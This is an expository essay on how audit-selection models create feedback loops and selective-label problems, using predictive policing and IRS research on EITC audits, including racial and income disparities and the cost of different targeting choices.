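Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled software that sends police to places where they have found crime before. In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds one ball for each past find, colored by area. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that color.
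2. The officer finds a crime there with a fixed probability, which is the area's true crime rate.
3. After a find, the officer adds another ball of that color to the urn.

An area with more past finds gets more visits, and more visits bring more finds.

In a version of this example with claimants instead of areas, two equally large groups, A and B, each have 20 percent wrong claims. In the past the agency made 300 checks in group A and 200 in group B, and found 60 and 40 wrong claims. If it splits the next 500 checks in proportion to past finds, A gets 300 and B gets 200, which on average produce 60 and 40 finds. The 60:40 split persists and looks better supported every year, even though both groups have the same share of wrong claims.

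The starting split persists only on average, because chance also affects the outcome. If A and B have equal error rates and the urn starts with *a* balls for A and *b* balls for B, A's long-run share of checks is a random draw from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. For Beta(60, 40), the average is 60 percent and the draw usually falls between 50 and 70 percent. If the agency starts with only 6 finds for A and 4 for B, A has about a one in twelve chance of ending up with more than 80 percent of the checks, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with the majority. The true error rate that A and B share has no effect on the final split.

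Most agencies start from the highest score instead of drawing lots. If all 500 checks each year go to the group with more past finds, they concentrate at once:

| Time | Total finds (A : B), checks split in proportion | A's share | Total finds (A : B), all checks to the leader | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 : 40 | 60% | 60 : 40 | 60% |
| After 1 year | 120 : 80 | 60% | 160 : 40 | 80% |
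| After 2 years | 180 : 120 | 60% | 260 : 40 | 87% |
| After 5 years | 360 : 240 | 60% | 560 : 40 | 93% |

Even when the officer draws lots, a small real difference between areas eventually concentrates all visits in the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues show that with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the long-run chance of a visit to the 10 percent area is zero. But this concentration can be very slow. Finds in the 11 percent area grow roughly as the 1.1th power of finds in the 10 percent area, so for finds to go from an even split to 90:10, those in the 10 percent area would have to grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

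This happens faster when the differences are larger and when records expire. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. Within 1,000 days, the urn model was sending all the police to the area with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, that area should have received 57 percent of the police when paired with the area that had the second-most recorded incidents.

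Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding finds in proportion to how often the agency checks each group. If checks are split 60:40, the agency keeps each find from group A with 40 percent probability and each find from group B with 60 percent probability. The year's 60 and 40 finds shrink to 24 each on average, and the split of checks drifts toward 50:50. The agency can also divide each group's finds by its share of checks, which gives 100 for both groups (60/0.6 and 40/0.4). Survey statisticians have used this weighting, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true proportions. PredPol, a commercial policing program, did too when the researchers filtered its input, although its predictions stayed noisy.

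The correction reweights what checks find, so it can't help a group that nobody checks. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't. In tax audits, the assumption doesn't hold whenever the agency counts an unanswered letter as an error found.

### From policing to audits

An agency that checks more claims from one group will find more errors there, just as police find more crime where they patrol more. But the urn model includes only the number of finds, while a tax agency also knows how many claims it checked. If it finds 60 errors in 300 checks of group A and 40 in 200 checks of group B, it can work out that the error rate is 20 percent in both. If it instead trains a model on all 10,000 claims from each group and treats the unchecked ones as correct, the error rate would appear to be 0.6 percent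 in A and 0.4 percent in B, making A look one and a half times as risky.

Police also get more outside information than tax agencies do, because residents report crimes that no officer saw, which weakens the feedback loop. If the true crime rates in two areas are 10 and 11 percent, and reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the formula in Ensign and colleagues gives the 10 percent area 46.4 percent of the visits. The correct share is 47.6 percent. Without any reports, the formula would give that area no visits. Hardly anyone tells the IRS that a grandmother miscounted the months a child lived with her. The nearest equivalent to a crime report is a second return that claims the same child, which exposes an error without an audit.

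The goals also differ. Ensign and colleagues want police allocated in proportion to crime, but an agency that wants to correct as many claims as possible, and knows only each group's error rate, has good reason to send every check to a group with 11 percent errors rather than one with 10 percent. Concentrating checks on one group therefore doesn't prove by itself that a model is faulty. But the 89 percent of that group whose claims are right then receive all the unnecessary checks, and the agency won't notice if the other group's error rate later becomes higher.

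Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) study an enforcer in that position in *Predictive Enforcement*. They find that an enforcer who ignores how enforcement creates its own data can over-police places with a history of crime, and in some cases does no better than one who uses no data. In the revised version, *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2026), conditions change over time and the enforcer does not see the change directly. They show that past data are then worthless to an enforcer who considers only the present.

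### Filling in the missing answers

An agency could try to reason about the claims it didn't check. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that it set a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance that each unchecked claim is wrong, then choose the model that does best if the truth lies near whichever limit is worse for that model. For a standard scoring model (logistic regression), one round of retraining then lands within this distance of the model the agency would have built with all the answers:

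(R/γ) × E[(1 − O)(u − l)]

O is 1 for a checked claim and 0 for any other, R is the largest size a claim's features can have, and γ again measures how steeply the loss curves upward. The possible error therefore grows as a larger share of claims goes unchecked and as the agency knows less about them. A bank may approve half its applicants, but the IRS audits so few returns that almost every return would add its full u − l to the total.

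Assuming that similar claims have similar chances of being wrong can narrow the limits. If 20 percent of claims of one kind are wrong, the chance that a slightly different claim is wrong can't be far from 20 percent. In a simulation of lending with 100,000 observations a round, this assumption shrank the average gap between the limits to about 8 percentage points. The resulting model came closer than any rival to the one trained on all the answers. Adding data from earlier rounds to ordinary retraining gave almost no improvement.

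The method requires an estimate of how fast the chance of error can change from one claim to the next, and an agency can't get that estimate from claims it picked with a cutoff. In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues treated this rate as known. In a further test, they estimated it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method depends on some random selection.

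Missing answers also distort measures of fairness. An earlier paper, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), proves that three common measures can each show no disparity among the cases with known answers while a disparity exists in the population. One of them, applied to audits, compares the share of each group's wrong claims that are checked. Among claims the agency has checked, that share is 100 percent for both groups by definition, so an agency that ran this test on its own audit files would always pass.

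The agency could fill in the missing results with predictions, but its estimates would then include the errors in those predictions. If it compares the rates of wrong claims in two groups, the difference it calculates equals the true difference plus r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀, where r is the share of a group that goes unchecked and ε is the average prediction error among those people. Suppose both groups have a true error rate of 20 percent, 99 percent of each goes unchecked, and the model predicts 25 percent for the unchecked part of one group and 20 percent for the other. The agency would report a difference of about 5 points where none exists. Errors in the opposite direction could hide a real difference.

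To counter this, the paper's algorithm is rewarded for accepting some people it would otherwise have rejected, because their outcomes improve its predictions. In simulations built partly on real data, it came close to the fairness and performance of a system that had access to everyone's outcomes.

### What a random check costs and what it buys

When an agency checks a claim at random, it gives up the money it could have expected from checking the most suspicious remaining claim. In return, it gets a result from a part of the population that its model might never have selected. In machine learning, this is the choice between exploitation, which uses what the agency already knows, and exploration, which adds to it. The IRS uses research audits for exploration and operational audits for exploitation.

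Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both maximize revenue and estimate underreported tax across the population. The team, which included IRS staff, used research audits for 2006 to 2014, with about 500 items from each return. Since an examiner had audited every return, the team could work out what any selection method would have found. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and got the results a year late. It chose at random for the first two years. After that, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted how much tax an audit of each return would add.

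The team's method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, turns these predictions into chances of selection. It puts returns with similar predictions into bins, draws a bin with a probability that rises with its predicted yield, and picks a return from that bin at random. One setting controls how strongly it favors bins with high predicted yields. Because each return's chance of selection, p, is known, the method can also estimate average underreporting in the whole population. It uses Horvitz–Thompson weighting again, multiplying each audit result by 1/p, so a return with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 returns.

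| Method | Unpaid tax found | Audits with a change under $200 | Bias of population estimate | Spread of estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best for revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier version | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
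| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Averaged over 5,400 audits, choosing only the highest predictions found about $8,100 per audit and choosing at random found about $2,400, so each random audit gave up roughly $5,700. The figure would be different for EITC claims because the research sample overrepresents people with high incomes. Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of the bias and gave up 5 to 7 percent of the revenue, a loss too small to distinguish from chance.

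Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates varied a great deal from run to run, however. Combining bias and spread as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a typical error of about 10 percent for the method with a tenth of audits chosen at random, 15 percent for all-random audits and 25 to 31 percent for Adaptive Bin Sampling. In a single year, then, a biased estimate was likely to be the closest. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that the bias stays small. An agency can also reduce random variation by pooling several years of audits, but pooling does not remove bias.

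Choosing only the highest predictions found the most money, which seems to contradict the urn model. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the program explored by accident, because its predictions were noisy and the mix of returns changed every year. They warn that this might not be enough with more returns and a larger budget. The program also had results from 600 random audits before its first selection and from 600 more before its second. An agency that has audited only the returns its model picked would start from a much worse position.

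Exploring in the wrong places can also be wasteful. Another method in the test gave extra weight to returns with uncertain predictions. It audited more high-income people than the method that chose the highest predictions, but found no more money. Predictions at high incomes may be uncertain because similar returns really differ or because examiners miss things, and one more audit wouldn't resolve the uncertainty in either case.

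Part of the burden of random audits falls on the people selected. Out of 600 audits, choosing at random produced about 100 more no-change cases than choosing the highest predictions. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for "No Change" National Research Program Audits* (2024) lists the burdens as fees for a tax professional, time spent gathering documents, and stress. The service, an independent office within the IRS, wants Congress to compensate people whose research audits end with no change, unless there was fraud. This would shift the cost to the government, which benefits from what it learns in these audits.

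### Research audits chosen with AI

The IRS already keeps one of its main selection models out of the feedback loop. The Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a scoring formula from 1969, is trained only on research audits, unlike the Dependent Database's old scoring model.

TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) describes newer models that don't use audit results for training. For each line of a return, they predict the amount from the other lines and score the gap between the predicted and reported amounts. This avoids selective labels, but an unusual return may still be correct. A pilot on individual returns suggested that one of these models would bring in more tax per hour of audit work but also have a higher no-change rate, and the IRS had not decided whether to use it.

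TIGTA urged the IRS to feed audit results back into such models, for example by dropping any issue that repeatedly leads to no adjustment. That could reintroduce selective labels, since the results would cover only the returns the IRS chose to audit. TIGTA also suggested learning from issues that examiners added on their own initiative. These would include some issues the model had missed, but again only on returns already under audit.

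DIF's accuracy is limited by the research sample behind it, which the IRS has cut from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to around 14,000 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2018. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reviews a pilot in which the IRS tries to get more from the smaller sample by using AI models to choose it. For tax year 2019, the IRS picked 4,000 returns in the traditional way and 4,000 with the new models, which predict the risk of error and the amount of tax at stake. It then dropped the traditional method.

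The new approach draws two samples. For the first, of 1,500 returns, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen kinds of error, then picks at random within each group. Every return has some chance of selection, so the results can still represent the population. The second, of 2,500 returns, favors returns where an audit is likely to change the tax by a large amount. This second sample is closer to exploitation, although the IRS counts both as research.

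According to GAO, the sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year from people who claimed the EITC, and now includes fewer than 500. If about 30 percent of claims were wrong, a simple random sample of 2,500 would estimate that rate to within about 1.8 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 4. Under 2018 federal guidance, the margin was supposed to be 3 points or less, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion.

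To make up for the smaller number of research audits, the IRS is exploring ways to combine them with operational audits, which are much harder to reweight. When an agency works down a ranked list until it runs out of staff, returns below the stopping point have no chance of selection, so no audited return can represent them.

Even random audits can miss errors. The IRS adjusts the results of its research audits for errors it believes examiners missed, and this raised its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. A model trained on the unadjusted results would learn only the kinds of error that examiners are good at finding.

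GAO found that the IRS had adopted the new sampling method before evaluating it. No set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models. Some papers were still drafts, and one conflicted with others. Officials said they hadn't finished the documentation because the project was a pilot. They planned to judge the pilot by measures such as the no-change rate and the average tax adjustment, but had set no targets. Those measures suit operational audits better than research samples, which are meant to find new kinds of error. A research sample could score well on both measures by concentrating on known kinds of error, and miss new ones as a result.

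By August 2025 the IRS had met three of GAO's recommendations by documenting how it chose the models, how to run them and when to update them. It had also written an evaluation plan, although one part was still in development. In May 2025 officials said work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

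## What random audits show about who is selected and why

Henderson and colleagues used research audits to compare how much money different selection methods would find. The same audits can also show whose returns each method would pick. Two teams with some members in common and access to IRS records studied this using returns from the early 2010s, one looking at race and the other at income.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared Black taxpayers with all other taxpayers. It used about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014, the 780,627 operational audits of those returns, and 71,878 research audits from tax years 2010 to 2014. The research team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

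### Estimating race from a name and an address

The IRS doesn't record race, so the team estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from three facts: first name (F), surname (S) and neighborhood (G). The method uses Bayes' rule:

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black) ÷ (that product + the same product for everyone else)

Suppose 12 percent of people are Black. A man's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, his surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in his neighborhood. Multiplying the starting odds of 12 to 88 by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives odds of 288 to 88, or a probability of about 77 percent that he is Black.

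The first-name figures came from mortgage applications, the surname figures from the 2010 census, and the neighborhood figures from Census Bureau estimates for areas of 600 to 3,000 people. The team had all three for 73 percent of returns and used whichever were available for the rest. Multiplying the factors assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which isn't quite true because relatives share surnames and often live near each other.

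Elzayn and colleagues kept these probabilities and used them in two ways, because converting them to yes-or-no labels would have misclassified many people. In North Carolina, where voter records include self-reported race, counting everyone above 50 percent as Black would have missed about a third of Black taxpayers, and about a third of the people labeled Black would not have been Black.

A weighted average splits each return between the groups. The man in the example counts as 0.77 of a return in the Black audit rate and 0.23 of a return in the other group's rate. A regression instead fits a line showing how the audit rate rises with the probability of being Black, and extends it to 0 and 100 percent.

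The two methods can give very different estimates of the gap. Suppose half of all taxpayers have an 80 percent probability of being Black and the IRS audits 2.6 percent of them, while the other half have a 20 percent probability and the IRS audits 1.4 percent. The weighted average gives audit rates of 2.36 percent for Black taxpayers and 1.64 percent for others, a gap of 0.72 points. In the regression, the audit rate rises by 1.2 points as the probability rises by 60 points, so the estimated gap over the full 100 points is 2 points.

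The true gap depends on whether audit rates differ by race among people with the same name and neighborhood. If they don't, perhaps because audits depend on income and income varies by neighborhood, the gap is 0.72 percentage points. If the audit rate is 3 percent for Black taxpayers and 1 percent for others, regardless of name or neighborhood, the gap is 2 points. If both patterns hold to some degree, the gap is between 0.72 and 2 points.

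Elzayn and colleagues proved this in general. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audits a return, B whether the taxpayer is Black, and b the estimated probability. In a large sample:

- weighted average = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- regression = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Cov(Y, B | b) is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. Cov(Y, b | B) is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are audited more. If both are positive on average and the probabilities are accurate, the weighted average underestimates the audit gap and the regression overestimates it, so the true gap lies between the two results.

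To check the signs of the two covariances, the team matched about 2.5 million North Carolina tax records to voter records. Both covariances were clearly positive among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. Among people who didn't claim the EITC, Cov(Y, b | B) was indistinguishable from zero, so the regression may not give an upper bound for them.

### The gap in audit rates

For tax year 2014, the estimated audit rate was 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for everyone else using the weighted average, and 1.71 and 0.36 percent using the regression. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. In the matched North Carolina records, reweighted to resemble the whole country, the gap by self-reported race was 1.28 points.

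The IRS audits Black taxpayers more often partly because they claim the EITC about twice as often as others, and it audits EITC returns more than four times as often as other returns. But the gap was also wide among people who claimed the credit. The IRS audited 2.99 percent of Black claimants and 1.04 percent of other claimants by the weighted average, and 3.73 and 0.85 percent by the regression. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

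How much each factor contributes depends on how the gap is broken down. In the breakdown that Elzayn and colleagues prefer, unequal audit rates among EITC claimants account for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap. Their alternative breakdowns range from 32 to 83 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* describes preliminary work in which IRS researchers calculated that auditing Black and other EITC claimants at equal rates would narrow the gap as much as auditing EITC and non-EITC returns at equal rates. The IRS's focus on the credit may therefore matter as much as which claimants it chooses to audit.

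Nearly all of the gap came from audits by mail. In office and field audits, where an examiner meets the taxpayer, the gap was at most 0.02 percentage points. Among EITC claimants, returns selected through the Dependent Database accounted for 78.5 percent of the gap. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed children, at more than 4 percentage points.

The database picks returns automatically and doesn't use race, so an examiner's prejudice can't explain who gets these audits. Something on the returns or in the matching records must differ by race. Income, family type and the use of a paid preparer explain only part of the difference by race. Adjusting for all three lowered the weighted-average gap among claimants from 1.96 to 1.42 points.

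Differences in unpaid tax do not fully explain why the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate. Elzayn and colleagues divided claimants into eleven bands, from those who had underpaid nothing to those who had underpaid the most. Black claimants tended to fall in higher bands than others, but the IRS also audited them at a higher rate within every band.

### Choosing a different target

The team then simulated other ways of picking EITC returns. They took the research audits of people who claimed the credit, weighted them to represent all claimants, and ranked them. They selected returns from the top of the ranking until they reached 1.45 percent of claimants, the share the IRS audited.

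The researchers ranked returns by total unpaid tax from any source and, separately, by the amount overclaimed in three refundable credits (the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit). They made each ranking twice, once using the actual amount, which no agency could know in advance, and once using the prediction of a random forest trained on other research audits. The predictions used largely the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns.

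| Ranking of EITC returns | Black claimants selected | Other claimants selected |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

These rates come from the weighted average, which also implies that about a fifth of claimants are Black. Black claimants made up about 43 percent of those the IRS audited. Ranking claimants for audit by actual unpaid tax would lower that share to about 11 percent, and ranking them by actual overclaimed credits would lower it to about 33 percent.

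The exact rates are uncertain. If the research sample contained about 2,500 EITC returns a year, the top 1.45 percent over five years would be fewer than 200 returns, and the Black share among them could easily be off by several points. But an error of that size couldn't explain a fall from 43 to 11 percent.

The simulations explain the IRS's results only if the IRS's model is designed to find overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues saw details of the selection process that they weren't free to publish, so readers must rely on indirect evidence. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model that predicts overclaimed credits produces nearly the same racial gap as the IRS's practice. In 2014, the IRS's audits were heavily concentrated on returns with high predicted overclaims, but much less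 so on returns with high predicted unpaid tax. Together, this evidence is strong, although a quarter of EITC audits came from programs other than the Dependent Database.

### Children and hidden business income

Suppose a contractor with two children earns $120,000 but reports $20,000. He receives $5,000 in credits that he doesn't qualify for and avoids $25,000 in other taxes. Another man reports his wages correctly but gets $7,000 in credits by claiming two nephews who don't live with him. A model that targets overclaimed credits ranks the uncle higher, while one that targets total unpaid tax ranks the contractor higher because he underpaid by $30,000.

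The law caps credits, so no single return can overclaim more than several thousand dollars of them. Hidden income has no such limit. The simulated rankings therefore select very different people:

| Ranking | Average unpaid tax | Average overclaimed credits | Wrongly claimed a dependent | Underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total unpaid tax | $22,578 | $3,909 | 27% | 86% |
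| Predicted total unpaid tax | $10,164 | $2,174 | 4% | 84% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | $9,595 | $8,191 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | $5,952 | $5,144 | 33% | 31% |

These errors also differ by race. In the research audits, 27 to 31 percent of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 15 to 16 percent of non-Black claimants. Non-Black claimants more often underreported large amounts of business income. By the weighted average, 1.97 percent of them were among the tenth of business-income underreporters who left out the most, compared with 1.03 percent of Black claimants.

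Elzayn and colleagues didn't study why errors about children differ by race, but they point to marriage rates and the rules of the credit. A man who lives with his girlfriend and helps support her child generally can't claim that child, whereas a married stepfather can. Black parents are less likely to be married, so more of them live in families where the rules are easy to get wrong. A model that looks for errors about children will therefore find more of them among Black claimants, even if nobody meant to deceive the IRS.

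Selecting returns by predicted unpaid tax instead of predicted overclaims would not make audits more likely to hit people who owe no additional tax. About 90 percent of the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax contained some underpayment, compared with 89 percent of those with the highest predicted overclaims.

### Errors in prediction and missing fathers

Ranking claimants by actual overclaimed credits produces a gap of 1.08 points between Black and other claimants, compared with 1.95 points in practice. So even an agency that knew every overclaim in advance would have more than half of the gap if it kept the same target. The rest must have other causes, and Elzayn and colleagues found evidence that prediction errors are one of them.

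Among claimants whom a perfect ranking would not have selected, the simulated credit model selected 2.2 percent of Black claimants and 0.9 percent of others. Among those whom a perfect ranking would have selected, it missed 72 percent of Black claimants and 82 percent of others. Both differences raise the audit rate of Black claimants relative to other claimants.

The team divided the simulated model's gap into three parts:

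gap = (1 − c)(π₁ − π₀) + c(ν₀ − ν₁) + D(1 − ν₁ − π₁)

Here π is the share of a group that the model selects by mistake and ν is the share it misses, with subscript 1 for Black claimants and 0 for others. D is the gap under a perfect ranking, and c is the share of other claimants that a perfect ranking selects. The three parts are 1.33, 0.13 and 0.28 points, which add up to the model's gap of about 1.75. Most of the gap arises because the model selects returns by mistake more often when the claimant is Black.

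Selecting a return counts as a mistake here if its overclaim isn't among the very largest, even if the return is incorrect. About 86 percent of the returns that the model selected did overclaim a credit. A model with weak information will tend to select more returns from any group whose average overclaim is higher, so a difference in mistakes between groups doesn't prove that a particular record caused it.

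Research audits provide more direct evidence about the IRS's own tools. The Dependent Database includes a measure of how likely a claimant is to be ineligible to claim a child. Among claimants whose claims to children were sound, this measure wrongly marked 5 percent of Black claimants and 3 percent of others as high risk. Among those whose claims had problems, it missed 76 percent of Black claimants and 84 percent of others.

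The birth records used in the database are a likely source of such errors. The father's Social Security number was missing from the birth records for 54 percent of Black claimants' returns with children, compared with 37 percent for other claimants. The mother's number was missing for about 15 percent in both groups. A birth record is more likely to include the father if the parents were married at the time of the birth. The IRS's data may therefore fail to link an unmarried father to a child who lives with him, which fits the especially wide gap among unmarried men with children.

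The link remains suggestive because the IRS doesn't disclose how much weight it gives these records. Elzayn and colleagues also retrained their simulated model without the six of its twenty most important inputs that differed most by race. The retrained model found about as much money with a much smaller racial gap. This suggests that an agency can sometimes reduce a disparity with little loss of revenue and without changing its target, though the IRS may not be able to drop the same six inputs.

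### Whether a return is wrong, or by how much

An agency that targets total unpaid tax still has to decide whether to predict the chance of an error or its size. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) examines how this choice affects the distribution of audits by income. Vertical equity is the idea that a tax system should treat people differently where they differ in relevant ways, such as income.

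In the research audits, the tenth of taxpayers with the highest incomes were the most likely to have underpaid by more than $200 and had the highest average underpayment. But when 2014 returns were grouped into $10,000 income bands, the IRS's operational audit rate was higher in the lowest bands than in any others except those close to $1 million.

Black and colleagues trained several models on research audits of taxpayers at all incomes and had each select 0.644 percent of returns, the average audit rate for 2010 to 2014. Some models predicted the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200, and others predicted the amount understated. Linear discriminant analysis, which scores a return by adding up weighted facts about it, resembles the method the IRS has long used. Random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, can learn more complicated patterns.

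| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Chance of an error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% |
| Random forest | Chance of an error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% |
| Gradient boosting | Chance of an error | $4.1 billion | 4.2% |
| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.2 billion | 23.3% |
| Gradient boosting | Size of the error | $10.2 billion | 20.0% |

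The random forest that predicted the chance of an error was the most accurate at its task but found the least money. It selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. Errors on low- and middle-income returns are easier to predict with near certainty, so the model ranked those returns highest even when the amounts were small. The models that predicted the size of the error shifted audits toward people with high incomes, and the income distribution of their selections was close to that of a perfect ranking.

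An agency that judged these models by the no-change rate would choose the random forest with a rate of 3.5 percent. It would then give up about $7 billion a year compared with the other random forest and stop auditing the people who underpay most. But with the models that predict how much people underpay, five to seven times as many people go through an audit that finds nothing substantial. Most of them have high incomes and can bear an audit more easily, but Black and colleagues didn't measure the burden of audits on taxpayers.

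The team also tried standard corrections from algorithmic fairness research. When they trained the random forest to catch an equal share of wrong returns at every income level, the amount it found fell from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and the shares were still unequal once the team limited the number of audits. A simpler rule, that audit rates may never fall as income rises, reduced the amount found by only about $50 million. But changing what the model predicted moved audits toward high incomes and more than tripled the money found.

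The same change would not explain the racial gap among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues compared models that predict the chance of an error above $100 with models that predict the error's size. Predicting the chance narrowed the racial gap when the target was overclaimed credits but widened it when the target was total unpaid tax. The choice between targeting credits and targeting all unpaid tax matters more for the racial gap than the choice between predicting chance and predicting size.

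### What a different target would cost

Auditing an EITC return with business gross receipts above $25,000 cost the IRS an average of $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The IRS can settle a question about a child's address by asking for a school record, but finding a contractor's unreported cash may take an experienced examiner many hours.

Selecting audits by predicted unpaid tax instead of predicted overclaims would raise the share that involve substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent. The yearly cost of examining EITC returns would rise from $13 million to $134 million, and the unpaid tax found would rise from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. That is about $15 more unpaid tax found for each extra dollar spent. The figure would still be about $6 if examiners spent as many hours on these audits as they do on research audits, which take much longer.

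These figures support the change if the IRS can spend more. They point the other way if its budget is fixed. Audits of predicted overclaims find about $177 for each dollar of examiners' time and audits of predicted unpaid tax find about $31, so an agency with a fixed number of examiners would find more by keeping its cheap audits. (Both numbers look implausibly good because they leave out overhead, appeals and the work of collecting the money.)

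Black and colleagues found the same thing for taxpayers as a whole. They gave each model a budget of $125 million, their estimate of average yearly spending on examiners' time from 2010 to 2014. Audits of people in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When they selected returns by the money found per dollar spent, audits fell almost entirely on people with low incomes, whichever model made the predictions. When they ignored cost and worked down each model's list until the budget ran out, audits chosen with the random forest that predicted the size of an underpayment found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for the one that predicted the chance of an underpayment.

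Audits of low-income taxpayers cost the IRS little, partly because it handles most of them by mail and closes many without a reply from the taxpayer. This saves examiners' time whether or not the claim was correct. In a ranking by return on investment, that saving counts in favor of auditing more poor people.

Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher and Elzayn's coauthor, made a more basic criticism of the revenue estimates at a conference in June 2023, as Shaw reported in *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford’s Study on Black Audit*. Hertz said the estimates hold only if every audit is as thorough as a research audit, which takes about 18 hours. A typical EITC audit by mail takes about an hour and a half. He concluded that the IRS could not simply adopt the simulated policy in its operations.

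This objection is sound and also applies to the simulations by Black and colleagues. Both teams used research audits to estimate how much each audit would find, but used ordinary audits for their main cost figures. Examiners won't uncover $100,000 of hidden income by mailing a request for proof of a child's address. If every new audit took 18 hours, examiners could complete only one in the time they now spend on twelve mail audits.

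It doesn't overturn the finding about race, however. Hertz agreed that Black claimants would face fewer audits if the IRS designed its models to raise more revenue rather than to keep the no-change rate low. Elzayn and colleagues also ran a simulation that kept the share of audits on returns with substantial business income at its actual level. With that restriction, targeting total unpaid tax selected more Black claimants than it did without it, but still fewer than the IRS selected in practice or than targeting overclaimed credits did. So changing the target could narrow the gap even with the present mix of staff, though by less than the unrestricted simulation suggests.

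Other estimates of what audits yield are mixed. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) used the IRS's internal accounts and found that an extra dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. The Congressional Research Service cites a GAO estimate that the IRS collects about as much per hour from auditing EITC claimants as from auditing people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million. Neither estimate isolates EITC claimants who hide business income, and default audits may inflate the GAO estimate.

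### The case for policing credits paid in cash

Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit and House Republicans got tighter enforcement. The credit's error rate is also a reason to audit these claims. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS has estimated that 42 to 49 percent of EITC returns claimed the credit incorrectly.

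Ease of collection is another argument for this priority. About two-thirds of EITC audits take place before the IRS pays the refund, so the agency can withhold it. If the IRS finds that a contractor owes $30,000, it still has to collect the money. The simulations count what examiners say a taxpayer owes, without subtracting amounts that are overturned on appeal or never paid. They therefore overstate the advantage of pursuing hidden income, by an amount the studies don't estimate.

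If the IRS switched to the simulated policy, it would also miss more overclaimed credits. The average overclaim on a selected return would fall from $5,144 to $2,174. Over roughly 400,000 audits a year, the IRS would find about $1.2 billion less in overclaimed credits, although it would find more unpaid tax overall. Because improper payment figures leave out most of the tax gap, the IRS could look worse in its yearly statement while bringing in more money.

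Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, however. The law effectively sets a minimum number of research audits of EITC returns, but leaves the number of operational audits to the agency. Targeting unpaid tax also catches people who take public money as well as keeping their own, such as the contractor in the example, who received $5,000 from the government. Of the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax, 82 percent also overclaimed a refundable credit, because people who hide enough income appear poor enough to qualify.

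Deterrence could favor either kind of audit. Cheap audits by mail reach many people and may discourage false claims about children, while a few thorough audits may deter contractors who hear about them from each other. Both studies counted only what the audits would find. A complete comparison would also include deterrence and the harm to the people the IRS audits.
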